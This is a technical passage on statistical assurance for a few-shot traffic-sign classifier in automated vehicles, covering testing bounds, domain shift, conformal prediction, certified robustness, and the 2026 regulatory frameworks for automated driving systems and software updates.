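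Another reply is that engineers know something about a vehicle before its first test drive. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start with a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target $\epsilon$. Many prior distributions fit that belief, so they use the one that gives the least favourable result. After $n$ miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below a less ambitious limit $p$ is at least:

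$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

If the target is one hundredth of the human fatality rate and there is 90% prior confidence that a vehicle meets it, 69 million miles without a fatality are enough to claim human-level safety with 95% confidence. With 10% prior confidence, it takes 476 million miles. When fatalities occur, this method can also be stricter than the usual calculation, used in the RAND analysis. To show that the fatality rate is at least 20% below the human rate after 43 fatalities, it requires 79 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, compared with RAND's figure of about 5 billion.

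For our camera, 90% prior confidence in a failure rate of 1 in a million would reduce the test for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 29,956 images to about 7,500. With 10% prior confidence, it would need about 52,000. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that high prior confidence could come from simple safety systems that engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. We have no comparable source of confidence for a pictogram that the camera learned from five photographs.

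They also calculated how many miles a new version must drive after an update. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch. The old version needed fewer because its calculation assumed 90% confidence in the ambitious target, while the new version's assumes only that it is probably no worse than the old one. The same calculation applies to a move to another city, so even small doubts about whether old evidence still applies can add millions of miles of testing.

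### A bound on the error under shift

The bounds so far need test images from the conditions of use. Learning theory offers a way to bound the error in new conditions from the error in familiar ones. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a two-class problem with a source domain $S$, such as daylight, and a target domain $T$, such as wet nights. For every classifier $h$ in a family $\mathcal{H}$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$:

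$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2m')+\ln(2/\delta)}{m'}}+\lambda$$

- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the error rates in daylight and at night.
- $\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is the divergence between the two sets of images. For any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, one can compare how often they disagree in daylight and how often at night. The divergence is twice the largest difference over all pairs, and estimating it needs no labels.
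- The square root allows for estimating the divergence from only $m'$ unlabelled images in each domain. The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible the family is. For linear classifiers, it is the number of features plus one.
- $\lambda$ is the lowest total of daylight and night error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve.

We can calculate these terms for the example with two features. The boundary between deer signs and new signs was at 2, and darkness lowered the first feature by 2.5, so the camera misread four of the ten signs. If those ten points were the whole distribution, the sampling term would disappear. The daylight error is zero. The rate at which two linear classifiers disagree changes by at most 50 percentage points between daylight and darkness, so half the divergence is 0.5. Moving the boundary to 1.2 would classify all the daylight images correctly and misread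 one of the ten at night. No straight line has a lower combined error, so $\lambda$ is 0.1. Adding the terms gives a bound of 60%, while the true error is 40%.

Real images make the bound much weaker. O-FSCIL, the few-shot system that runs on a microcontroller, produces 256 features, so $d$ is 257 for a linear classifier on those features. For 95% confidence, the square-root term is 2.9 with 10,000 unlabelled images per domain, which makes the bound useless because no error rate exceeds 1. With a million images per domain, the term is still 0.35. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 1.8 billion images per domain.

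The divergence is also likely to be large. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a simpler version of it by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. The more accurate the classifier, the higher the divergence. A network can easily tell day from night, even if the difference has nothing to do with the pictogram. If a classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ separated source from target perfectly, the bound would be at least 100%.

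We can't estimate the missing terms from our five labelled images. We used all five to build the prototype, so none are left for an independent estimate of $\varepsilon_S$. They also come from one condition, so they can't show how the new sign's images differ at night. Unlabelled night footage from before the sign's introduction doesn't contain the sign. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labelled images from both domains. If the maker had enough labelled night images for that, it could test the camera on them and wouldn't need the bound.

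A few labelled night images would help in training, however. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a learner that gives weight $\alpha$ to errors on target images and $1-\alpha$ to errors on source images. The possible gap between this weighted error and the target error is at most:

$$(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+\lambda\right)$$

In the example, equal weights would cut the gap from 60 to 30 points. Giving a handful of night images more weight reduces the effect of the shift but makes the result depend more on which images the maker happened to get.

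### Why every method has to assume something

Suppose wet plates made deer signs look exactly like new signs do in daylight, and vice versa. If both signs were equally common, the distribution of unlabelled images would stay the same and the divergence would be zero, but the camera would misread every sign. Neither the daylight labels nor the night footage would reveal the change. The bound accounts for this through $\lambda$, which would be 1 because any classifier would get each kind of image right in one domain and wrong in the other.

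This example changes the relation between image and label, which real rain hardly does to such an extent. But ruling such changes out isn't enough. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three assumptions:

- The unlabelled images in the two domains are similar.
- Some classifier in the family does well in both.
- The probability of each label given an image is the same in both (covariate shift).

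If we drop either the assumption that the images are similar or the assumption that one classifier does well in both domains, the remaining two assumptions don't guarantee successful learning. Ben David, Lu and colleagues also show that giving more weight to training images that resemble the target images can greatly improve the result in one task and make it much worse in another, even when the data available to the learner look the same in both.

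These results apply to any learner without labelled target images, which includes our camera as long as all its photographs of the new sign were taken in daylight. A frozen backbone trained on thousands of old signs at night may still work, but the maker then assumes that darkness affects the new pictogram much as it affects the old ones.

More unlabelled footage can help under stronger assumptions, but the amount needed may be impractical. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the total sample needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of that sample can be unlabelled target images. This would suit a fleet that records plenty of footage, but the number of possible camera images is enormous.

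### Sets of labels with stated coverage

Instead of limiting how often one answer is wrong, conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers and a minimum probability that the right one is in it. The method starts with a score for how badly an image fits a label, for example its distance from the label's prototype. For each class, the maker computes the scores of $n$ calibration images that it didn't use to build the prototype. To promise coverage of $1-\alpha$, it takes the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold, where:

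$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The camera outputs a set of every label whose score is no higher than that label's threshold. Suppose the score is the image's distance from the label's prototype, five calibration images of the new sign have distances of 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0, and the threshold is the largest of these. For an image at a distance of 1.7, the set includes "new sign". If the image is also close enough to the deer prototype, the set contains both labels and narrows the sign only to those two.

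The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration images and the new image are equally likely to have come in any order. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any of the six ranks. It is the largest with probability 1/6, so the threshold of 2.0 covers it with probability 5/6, or 83.3%. A higher guarantee would require $k = 6$, but there are only five calibration scores, so the camera would have to include "new sign" in every set regardless of what the image shows. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration images, 99% needs 99, and 99.99% needs 9,999.

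If the maker builds the prototype from three photographs and calibrates with the other two, it can guarantee at most 66.7%. Full conformal prediction uses all five photographs for both purposes. For each candidate label, it temporarily adds the new image to the support set, recomputes the prototype and compares all six scores. Repeating the training for every candidate usually takes a lot of computation, but the prototype is an average, which takes hardly any time to update.

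Even 83.3% is an average over many possible sets of five calibration images. With the prototype fixed, a set of five has a one-in-twenty chance of producing a threshold whose true coverage is below 55%. The same calculation gives the 45% failure bound for five correct readings.

The premise also fails when the photographs were taken in daylight but the camera records the sign at night. If darkness moves images of the new sign 2.5 units away from the prototype, most will lie beyond the threshold of 2.0, so their prediction sets will leave out the correct label.

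Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for known shifts by weighting the calibration images. The weight $w(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ in use divided by its probability in calibration. The method has to allow for the possibility that the new image has the worst score of all, and *JAWS* (2022) writes this as a probability mass placed at infinity. For a new image $x$, that mass is:

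$$p_\infty=\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)+w(x)}$$

The guarantee for an informative set cannot exceed $1-p_\infty$. With five calibration images and equal weights, $p_\infty$ is 1/6, as before. If the calibration images have weight 1 and the new image has weight 4, because its kind is four times as common in use as in calibration, $p_\infty$ rises to 4/9 and the limit falls to 55.6%. If calibration could never have produced a night image, such an image has infinite weight and the limit is zero.

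Reweighting works better when the data include every condition but in the wrong proportions. Suppose the maker has 1,000 day images and 100 night images of a sign, while half of all encounters are at night. Each night image gets ten times the weight of a day image. For a new night image, $p_\infty$ is 0.5%, so the maker can promise up to 99.5%.

The formula requires the true weights, which the maker has to estimate. It also assumes that the same image always has the same label probabilities, and *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that the standard method requires a test distribution that doesn't depend on the training data. A fleet that collects the frames on which its current model is uncertain breaks that condition, because the model helps determine which images come next. The 2024 paper extends the theory to this kind of repeated feedback. *Conformal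 Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) covers cases in which the label probabilities change too, by combining reweighted source images with a sample from the target domain. For the new sign on a wet night, we would still have to obtain that sample. Conformal scores can also help a runtime monitor detect a shift, but detection doesn't restore the guaranteed coverage.

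### Using old signs as evidence for the new one

The maker has very few images of the new sign but can repeat the learning process on many old signs. *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) uses other tasks in this way to get smaller label sets when the new task has little data. Its guarantee assumes that the tasks are exchangeable, so the new task must be like another draw from the same collection.

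Suppose the maker takes each of the 124 old warning signs in TS-1M, teaches a camera to recognize it from five daylight photographs, and measures its failure rate on wet nights. If the new sign is exchangeable with the old ones, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 125. The probability that it fails more often than the worst old sign is then at most 1/125, or 0.8%, and the probability that it fails more often than the sixth-worst is at most 4.8%. If the sixth-worst has a failure rate of 12%, the maker can claim with about 95% probability that the new sign's failure rate is no more than 12%, even without any night images of it.

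That is a much more useful claim than the 45% bound from five images. But the maker needs enough night images to estimate each of the 124 failure rates accurately, and has to keep each stand-in sign out of the backbone's training, as in the earlier tests. The new sign may also differ in kind from the stand-ins. An authority might introduce it for a hazard that needs an unusually detailed pictogram, which would make the claim too optimistic, or redesign an existing sign to make it easier to read, which would make the claim too cautious.

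*PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning* (Park et al., 2022) separates uncertainty about the task from uncertainty about individual images. One experiment with health data required label sets that miss the correct answer at most 10% of the time, on at least 90% of future tasks. It allowed a 1 in 100,000 chance that an unlucky calibration sample would invalidate the guarantee. The paper's method met these limits, while a comparable conformal method exceeded the 10% limit on too many tasks.

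With a guarantee for 90% of tasks, our maker wouldn't know whether the new sign is among the other 10%. Park and colleagues name the need for enough calibration data as a limitation and warn that users who don't understand the guarantee's assumptions might misapply it. Getting the same assurance for one sign alone, with at most 10% misses and a 1-in-100,000 chance of being wrong, would take at least 110 calibration images of that sign. The old signs reduce this number only to the extent that they resemble the new one.

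### Proofs about changed images

Certified robustness is a guarantee for a single image. Randomised smoothing, a common method, adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent answer. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and at least a share $p_A>\tfrac12$ of all possible noisy copies would get that answer, it stays the same for every change to the image smaller than:

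$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, then $\sigma=0.25$ and $p_A=0.99$ give a radius $R$ of 0.58.

The computer can't classify every possible noisy copy, so it needs the binomial bound again. To show with 95% confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.99, it has to classify 299 copies and get the same answer every time. At 25 milliseconds per copy, this takes 7.5 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 200 metres. The maker could compute certificates at headquarters, but only for images it already has.

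A prototype classifier can also use smoothing by averaging the features of the noisy copies. If the backbone's feature vectors have length at most 1, a change of size $r$ in the image moves the averaged features by at most $r\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, or about $3.2r$ when $\sigma$ is 0.25. An image whose averaged features lie 0.3 from the class boundary therefore keeps its predicted class for every change smaller than about 0.09. This assumes that the prototypes stay fixed and that the average is exact.

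Weather and cameras cause much larger changes. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values. If light fog raises each of them by 0.1, the total change has a length of 22, which is 38 times the radius of 0.58. A different lens can shift the picture slightly. If a black stroke 20 pixels tall moves sideways by one pixel on a white background, 40 pixels switch between black and white, and the change has a length of about 11. The certificate doesn't cover a change that large, even though the sign looks the same to a person.

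A bound on feature changes has the same problem. In the example with two features, a typical new sign lay two units from the boundary, and any smaller change would have left its class unchanged. Darkness moved the sign by 2.5 units, so the certificate would have been correct but wouldn't have covered night conditions.

One could instead prove something about fog itself, using a formula. A simple one mixes each pixel value $x$ with a fog colour $a$:

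$$x_t=t\,x+(1-t)\,a$$

A proof might show that the camera's output stays the same for every $t$ from 0.6 to 1, however many pixels change. This is closer to what the maker wants. But the proof applies only to fog that matches the formula, whereas real fog gets thicker with distance and scatters light from the headlamps.

Other certificates concern the support set, the few labelled examples given to the classifier. *FCert* (2024) presents the first certified defence of few-shot classifiers against data poisoning, in which someone tampers with those examples. In tests with CLIP and DINOv2 on three image collections, it matched the accuracy of existing few-shot methods when there was no attack and was more robust than earlier defences.

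Our earlier example shows how such a guarantee can work. One blurred photograph moved the new sign's prototype so far that the camera misread a dirty deer sign at (1.8, 0). Suppose the camera used the median distance to each sign's five support images instead of the distance to their average. The dirty sign's median distance is 2.06 to the deer images and 2.42 to the new sign's images. Replacing one photograph of the new sign with any other picture can bring the second distance no lower than 2.20, so the camera will still read the sign as a deer. Two bad photographs could lower it to 1.20 and change the answer. The guarantee therefore covers one bad photograph of the new sign, but it doesn't cover errors that arise because all five photographs show daylight.

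Certificates can also cover a bounded change in the whole distribution of images. If at most a share $\eta$ of the images is replaced, the failure rate can rise by at most $\eta$. Going from 1% fog to 20% replaces 19% of the images, so the bound is 19.1%, although the true rate in the earlier example is 1.08%. A tighter version assumes that no kind of image becomes more than $\Gamma$ times as common. Fog becomes 20 times as common, so the bound is 20 times the old rate of 0.149%, or 3.0%. Both bounds are valid, but someone has to choose $\eta$ or $\Gamma$ before the change happens. If the test contained no fog, no finite $\Gamma$ would cover a change that introduces it.

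## What vehicle law asks for

A maker needs more than a good failure bound for the new sign to sell the car. The European Union, Japan and South Korea require type approval, while Canada and the United States let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), a summary from the law firm Bennett Jones, explains that countries in the first group recognise each other's type approvals, so a vehicle approved in one needs no further approval in another.

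### What an approval covers

Neither system certifies a neural network. The UN's new rule on self-driving vehicles, Regulation No. 185, covers the approval of motor vehicles "with regard to their Automated Driving Systems". An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within its operational design domain (ODD). The sign classifier is a small part of the ADS, and the authority treats the classifier's test scores only as evidence about the whole ADS.

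Suppose a supplier sells our camera to three carmakers. Each carmaker needs its own approval, even though all three cars run the same weights. In October 2026, the UK and its approval authority, the VCA, presented a paper with first thoughts on approving a driving system as a separate technical unit, in the way suppliers already get approvals for tyres, lamps and glazing. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs, an online registry of vehicle-regulation documents, this would avoid repeated assessments. But the requirements are hard to split between supplier and carmaker, one side may withhold information, and it is unclear who would be legally responsible. The paper suggests still validating the system in vehicles. That makes sense for a camera, because the same network gets different images behind a steeper windscreen or above brighter headlamps.

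The rules that apply also depend on what the car does with the reading. If an ADS uses it to drive, Regulation No. 185 applies. If it goes to a system that helps with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver control assistance systems, applies. It has been in force since 22 September 2024. If the car only displays the sign, neither regulation is aimed at that display. A maker could therefore use one classifier in three functions and need different evidence for each.

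### Adopted in June, but not yet in force everywhere

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) dealt with two parallel texts in June 2026. Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 Agreement, the treaty for countries that grant type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) belongs to the 1998 Agreement, whose parties include Canada, China and the United States. Their technical requirements are meant to be the same. Regulation No. 185 applies to cars, buses, goods vehicles and two categories of light vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

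Press reports and law firms usually give 24 June 2026 as the adoption date for both. That date is right for GTR 26. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that 11 countries and the EU established it that day by consensus vote, with Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstaining.

Regulation No. 185 was still legally a draft after the vote. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties on 30 July, and they have until 30 January 2027 to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force that day. A country that doesn't object can still give notice that it won't apply the regulation from that date.

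GTR 26 doesn't bind carmakers in a country until that country writes it into national law. A country that decides it can't do this has to give WP.29 its reasons in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Transport Canada says it may adjust the text to fit Canadian law and publish a draft for comment.

A guidance document is meant to explain how to apply both texts without adding obligations. It isn't final either. GRVA, the working party on automated vehicles that reports to WP.29, had it submitted to the November 2026 session as an informal paper. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists its possible adoption for the March 2027 session.

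### A standard without a pass mark

An automated driving system (ADS) must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The proposed guidance treats this as a general concept. The manufacturer explains how it applies the concept and may use one or more methods. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* adds that no single approach is presumed better.

For our sign, the maker could show attentive drivers the same wet-night scenes and count how often they read it correctly at 25 metres. If they do so 95% of the time, the maker could set the same target for the camera. Showing with 95% confidence that the camera misreads no more than 5% takes 59 independent images without an error. But the regulation's benchmark is for the whole driving system. A car that reads signs less reliably than a driver may still be as safe if it slows down earlier, while braking for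 signs that aren't there may make a car less safe even if its camera is better than a driver's eyes.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that the benchmark has no objective measure and that the draft gives no threshold for "sufficient" validation, so testing could go on without a defined end. The criticism is fair. Under the earlier test plan, one maker could collect 30 images in each of 144 test cells and another could collect 300 in each, and both could say that they had covered the ODD. The first maker's bound on the failure rate in a cell would be about 10%, and the second's would be about 1%.

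The Alliance objected to two other requirements in the draft as too absolute. One is that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance said that blocked sensors and physical limits on stopping distance make some collisions unavoidable, and asked for a standard of unreasonable risk instead.

The other is that the ADS must comply with the traffic rules where it operates. A system that complies may stop doing so when an authority introduces a new sign or changes existing signs or the rules behind them. The Alliance argues that traffic rules differ too much between places, and change too often, for regulators to handle a separate software version for each. For signs, a maker could put every country's classes into one version and use the car's position to choose among them. A car in Poland would then not mistake a Polish triangular sign for a similar Spanish one,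 but the maker would have to test each country's list, and a position error that put the car on the wrong side of a border would select the wrong list.

A car that misses a warning sign may still detect the hazard. GRVA's experts noted that one annex lists the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. A car that misreads a deer sign must still respond to a deer on the road. How much the misreading matters depends on what else in the car would catch it, which the classifier's score doesn't measure.

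### What the manufacturer has to show

In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The safety management system is the manufacturer's set of procedures for keeping the ADS safe from design to the end of its use, and UN News (2026) reports that it must be audited. According to Sandhu and colleagues, the duties also extend to suppliers. For the camera, an auditor might ask who checks the labels of support photographs, how the firm hears about new signs and who may release a prototype. Good answers show only that the firm has a way of finding out whether the camera reads the sign at night.

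The safety case has to show that the ADS presents no unreasonable risk, using evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads across the whole ODD. Track and road tests for the sign would use the printed plates and stand-in signs from the earlier test plan, and simulation would fill some of the remaining cells.

A manufacturer's test environments, including its simulators, have to meet credibility criteria. A June 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also require the manufacturer to document the scope and limitations of each chain of simulation tools. A manufacturer whose simulator models dry daylight well but not water on the windscreen should record that limitation, and then it can't use simulated rain as its main evidence of how the system performs in rain. The Alliance supported combining the three kinds of test but called the simulation rules too prescriptive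 because some of them cover the qualifications of individual staff.

The manufacturer chooses the ODD, so it could leave out the cells it couldn't test, such as rain on unlit roads. But the car then has to notice those conditions and stop using the ADS, since driving outside the ODD is an event the manufacturer must report. For example, the car might not have to read signs in heavy rain, but it would have to recognise when the rain is too heavy for it to read them.

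The rules for the authority's assessment also have gaps. In a September 2026 paper, the UK lists requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment provision, and assessments that match no requirement. It asks whether WP.29 should align, simplify or remove the assessment section. Until this is settled, two authorities could examine the same test results for our camera differently.

### After the sale

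Once cars with an ADS are on the road, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, file follow-up reports within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. The critical events listed in the Mondaq article include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications. The car also carries a data recorder.

Misreading a sign is not on that list. In the earlier fleet example, cars pass the new sign 100 times and miss it ten times. If no collision or emergency manoeuvre follows, the reports leave out those ten misses. The maker has to look for them itself, for instance by checking fleet recordings made near known locations of the new sign.

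Measuring near misses would reveal some problems earlier than crash reports do. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on near-miss indicators, using a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But this indicator wouldn't detect that a car had missed a warning sign on an empty road, because there would be no vehicle ahead.

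### Whether a car may learn the sign by itself

A car that passes the new sign every day could collect its own examples and improve its prototype. Sandhu and colleagues cover this under the heading "Prohibition on self-modifying AI", but they write only that the framework assumes the software won't learn in the vehicle in a way that changes how it drives in real time.

A rule that prohibits vehicle systems from learning while driving differs in law from a rule written on the assumption that they don't. Under a prohibition, an authority would have to refuse such a system, however good the evidence for it. Rules based on the assumption may include no procedure for assessing the system. The manufacturer would have trouble getting approval in either case for now, but only a prohibition would have to be repealed before anyone could seek it.

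Other documents also point to an assumption that regulators have held for years. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a paper on AI in vehicles, learning in regulated safety systems currently "does not occur as incremental training in the field". Neither that summary nor the law firm quotes a paragraph that forbids such training. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that, before May 2021, an expert told GRVA that continuous learning in an individual vehicle was an open issue for regulators. In December 2025, the associations of carmakers and suppliers asked for clarification of what the draft GTR says about AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025). It is therefore safer to say that the framework leaves no room for in-vehicle learning than that it bans it.

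It also matters what counts as learning. If the rule were only about changing existing weights, a car could add any number of prototypes without breaking it. The law firm's wording refers to driving behaviour, which is a better test, because a new prototype changes the car's answers as surely as new weights do. By that test:

- A car may record images of the new sign and send them to the manufacturer, since this doesn't change how it drives.
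- It may also compute a prototype of its own and send that in, as long as it doesn't use it.
- It may not start using that prototype by itself.
- Test-time adaptation falls on the wrong side as well, however few parameters it changes.

These cases apply one sentence from a summary, and an authority could judge them differently. The first two should hold under any reading of that sentence.

### Releasing the sign as a software update

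If cars don't learn on the road, the manufacturer has to retrain the system. According to the same paper on AI, retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer has to verify and validate again, submit for a new assessment and release as a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156. GRVA has held this view for some time. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an expert from the carmakers' association supports GRVA's view that a new version of AI software is subject to approval if the software is relevant to the type approval.

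Test results describe the version of the classifier that was tested. After an update, the manufacturer has to show how far the old results still apply to the new version, which depends on what changed.

Regulation No. 156 covers both software updates and the manufacturer's procedures for them. The manufacturer must know which software is in each vehicle, protect updates against tampering, and determine whether an update affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing the update. GRVA adopted further amendments on software identification in September 2026, so manufacturers should check which version of the rules applies to their approval.

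After the authority publishes the design of our sign, engineers at headquarters would add a prototype to the classifier. This addition can change how the camera reads old signs. It is therefore unconvincing to argue that, because nobody ran gradient descent, this isn't retraining, or that the prototype is only new data, like a new street on a map.

The engineers give the classifier a new version number and test it. If they kept the backbone frozen, they can argue that the archive check is enough for the old signs, but if they tuned it, they have to repeat the whole test. Either way, they have to test the new sign in the full set of test cells, on the compressed network and on each chip in the range.

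The next step is to decide whether the update affects the approval. It probably does if an ADS relies on the sign to choose its speed, and the authority would then get an updated safety case. It might not if the car only displays the sign. The manufacturer then sends the update to the fleet and watches for errors. Until a car receives the update, it has to drive safely past the sign without recognizing it.

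This is slow compared with the quarter of a second a chip can take to learn a class. Several countries may change signs in one year, and each change starts the process again. The maker can save work by collecting new signs and releasing them together, but cars then get them later.

The Netherlands proposed a different solution in a presentation to an expert group in October 2026. The proposal has no legal force. It would use an AI management system to regulate the manufacturer's procedures for data, model development, testing and changes, which would avoid product-specific tests and a new approval for each model update. This would suit a frozen backbone with an added prototype, because the procedure can specify an exact check and a threshold for failure. It would be riskier for a tuned backbone, because every answer may have changed and nobody outside the firm would examine the new version.

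If each car learned on its own, none of these steps would work as intended. The manufacturer would have to validate every car's version separately, and could start only after the car had changed.

### Rules with a numerical pass mark

Narrower functions have more traditional rules, with a fixed test and threshold. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2021/1958 sets these for intelligent speed assistance, which tells drivers the speed limit and warns them when they exceed it, and UN Regulation No. 152 sets them for emergency braking in cars and vans. Such rules avoid the Alliance's complaint because a manufacturer knows when it has passed, but a few-shot component that passes the test can still fail under distribution shift.

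If a speed-limit function had to give the correct limit over, for example, 90% of a 400-kilometre drive, it could be wrong over 40 kilometres and still pass. A camera that misread a newly introduced sign design every time would still score 97% if that design governed 12 kilometres of the route and the camera was right on the rest. The function may also use a map, which can supply the right limit when the camera has the wrong one. This helps the driver, but a pass is then weak evidence of the camera's accuracy. Where the map is out of date, for instance because the limit changed along with the sign, the camera's mistake would reach the driver.

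The conditions during the drive matter just as much. A drive on two dry days and one dry night doesn't test how the camera performs in rain. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because a camera could read 100% of signs on that drive and 20% on a wet night. A test of speed-limit recognition would also leave out our warning sign.

Emergency braking tests have a similar weakness. They use standard targets, such as a car and a pedestrian dummy, on a dry track in good light. If a supplier adds strollers to its detector from five examples, the detector can pass without ever detecting a stroller, because the test doesn't include one. A handful of successful runs also gives only a weak bound on the failure rate, even for the conditions on the track.

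Fixed tests are useful for finding systems that fail in easy conditions, and they allow a fair comparison between cars, but their results apply only to the conditions specified in the rule. The safety-case approach in principle covers every condition in the ODD, but it lets the manufacturer and its assessor decide how much evidence is enough. For a camera system that learned a new sign in daylight, the most useful rule would combine the two approaches and set a maximum failure rate for that sign in each group of conditions, but none of the rules described here sets such a rate.

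### Europe, China and the United States

The EU had rules for driverless vehicles before the UN did. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve the ADS of fully automated vehicles, and its current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. It contains performance requirements and tests. According to a recital in the text on EUR-Lex, automated driving is so complex that manufacturers must supplement these with documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios throughout its life. The approach is therefore close to that of UN Regulation No. 185, which also covers vehicles with a driver on standby. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to add the UN regulation to its type-approval rules shortly.

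The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including on data quality and robustness, but most of them don't apply directly to vehicle systems like our camera. Instead, the Commission has to take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A carmaker should therefore look for its duties in type-approval law, and watch for the AI Act's requirements to appear there later.

China went further with a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, which appeared on 30 July 2026 and covers passenger and goods vehicles that drive themselves, with or without a person on standby. At a GRVA session in January, China's representative said the national rules were based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the person on standby doesn't take over, for example, the car must be able to change lanes and try to stop at the roadside without blocking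 traffic. It may stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Low confidence in a camera's readings on a wet night could therefore trigger a manoeuvre that has to meet fairly exact requirements.

The United States voted for GTR 26 but has not turned it into domestic law. US safety standards must be objective enough for a manufacturer to test its own vehicles against them. The Alliance argues that rules about safety management and safety cases instead regulate a firm's internal processes, but it supported adopting the GTR internationally. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) reviews how 81 existing standards apply to vehicles with unusual designs, particularly automated ones. Since July 2026, NHTSA has been collecting comments for new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, testing and safety management. Comments close on 31 July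 2027.

| Rule | Legal force | Key date |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Binding where a country applies it | End of objection period, 30 January 2027 |
| GTR 26 | None until a country adopts it into national law | Established 24 June 2026 |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Binding in the EU | Current version, 24 March 2026 |
| GB 44721:2026 | Binding in China | New types from 1 July 2027, all types from 1 July 2028 |
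| NHTSA guidance | Voluntary | Comments until 31 July 2027 |

A manufacturer selling in all three markets would probably do best with one safety case that meets the strictest of these rules. A US manufacturer can certify its car without submitting a safety case, but it would need most of the same evidence to know whether the camera works.

GRVA's drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments to the UN texts, with final proposals due by January 2029, GlobalAutoRegs reports. One subject is end-to-end driving, in which a single network does everything from perception to decisions. Japan has raised the difficulty of reproducing such a network's behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. Adding our sign to such a network would also be harder. With a separate classifier, engineers can compare its outputs before and after the update and count the old signs it now classifies differently.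 An end-to-end network may have no output that names the sign, so engineers would have to look for the change in how the car drives.

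## Making the safety case for the component

A safety case for our camera has to connect the camera's test results to the claim that the car poses no unreasonable risk when it meets the new sign. The law may require a manufacturer to supply a safety case, but the manufacturer has to work out the argument. Four standards help with this, and a Swedish research project has published a complete safety case for a pedestrian detector, which manufacturers can use as an example.

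### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken wire, a corrupted memory cell or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could control it, which gives an integrity level from A to D. At level D, the usual target for random hardware failures that could cause the hazard is fewer than one per 100 million hours. This target doesn't apply if the camera mistakes a wet new sign for a deer sign while every chip and line of code works as designed, because such a misreading isn't a fault.

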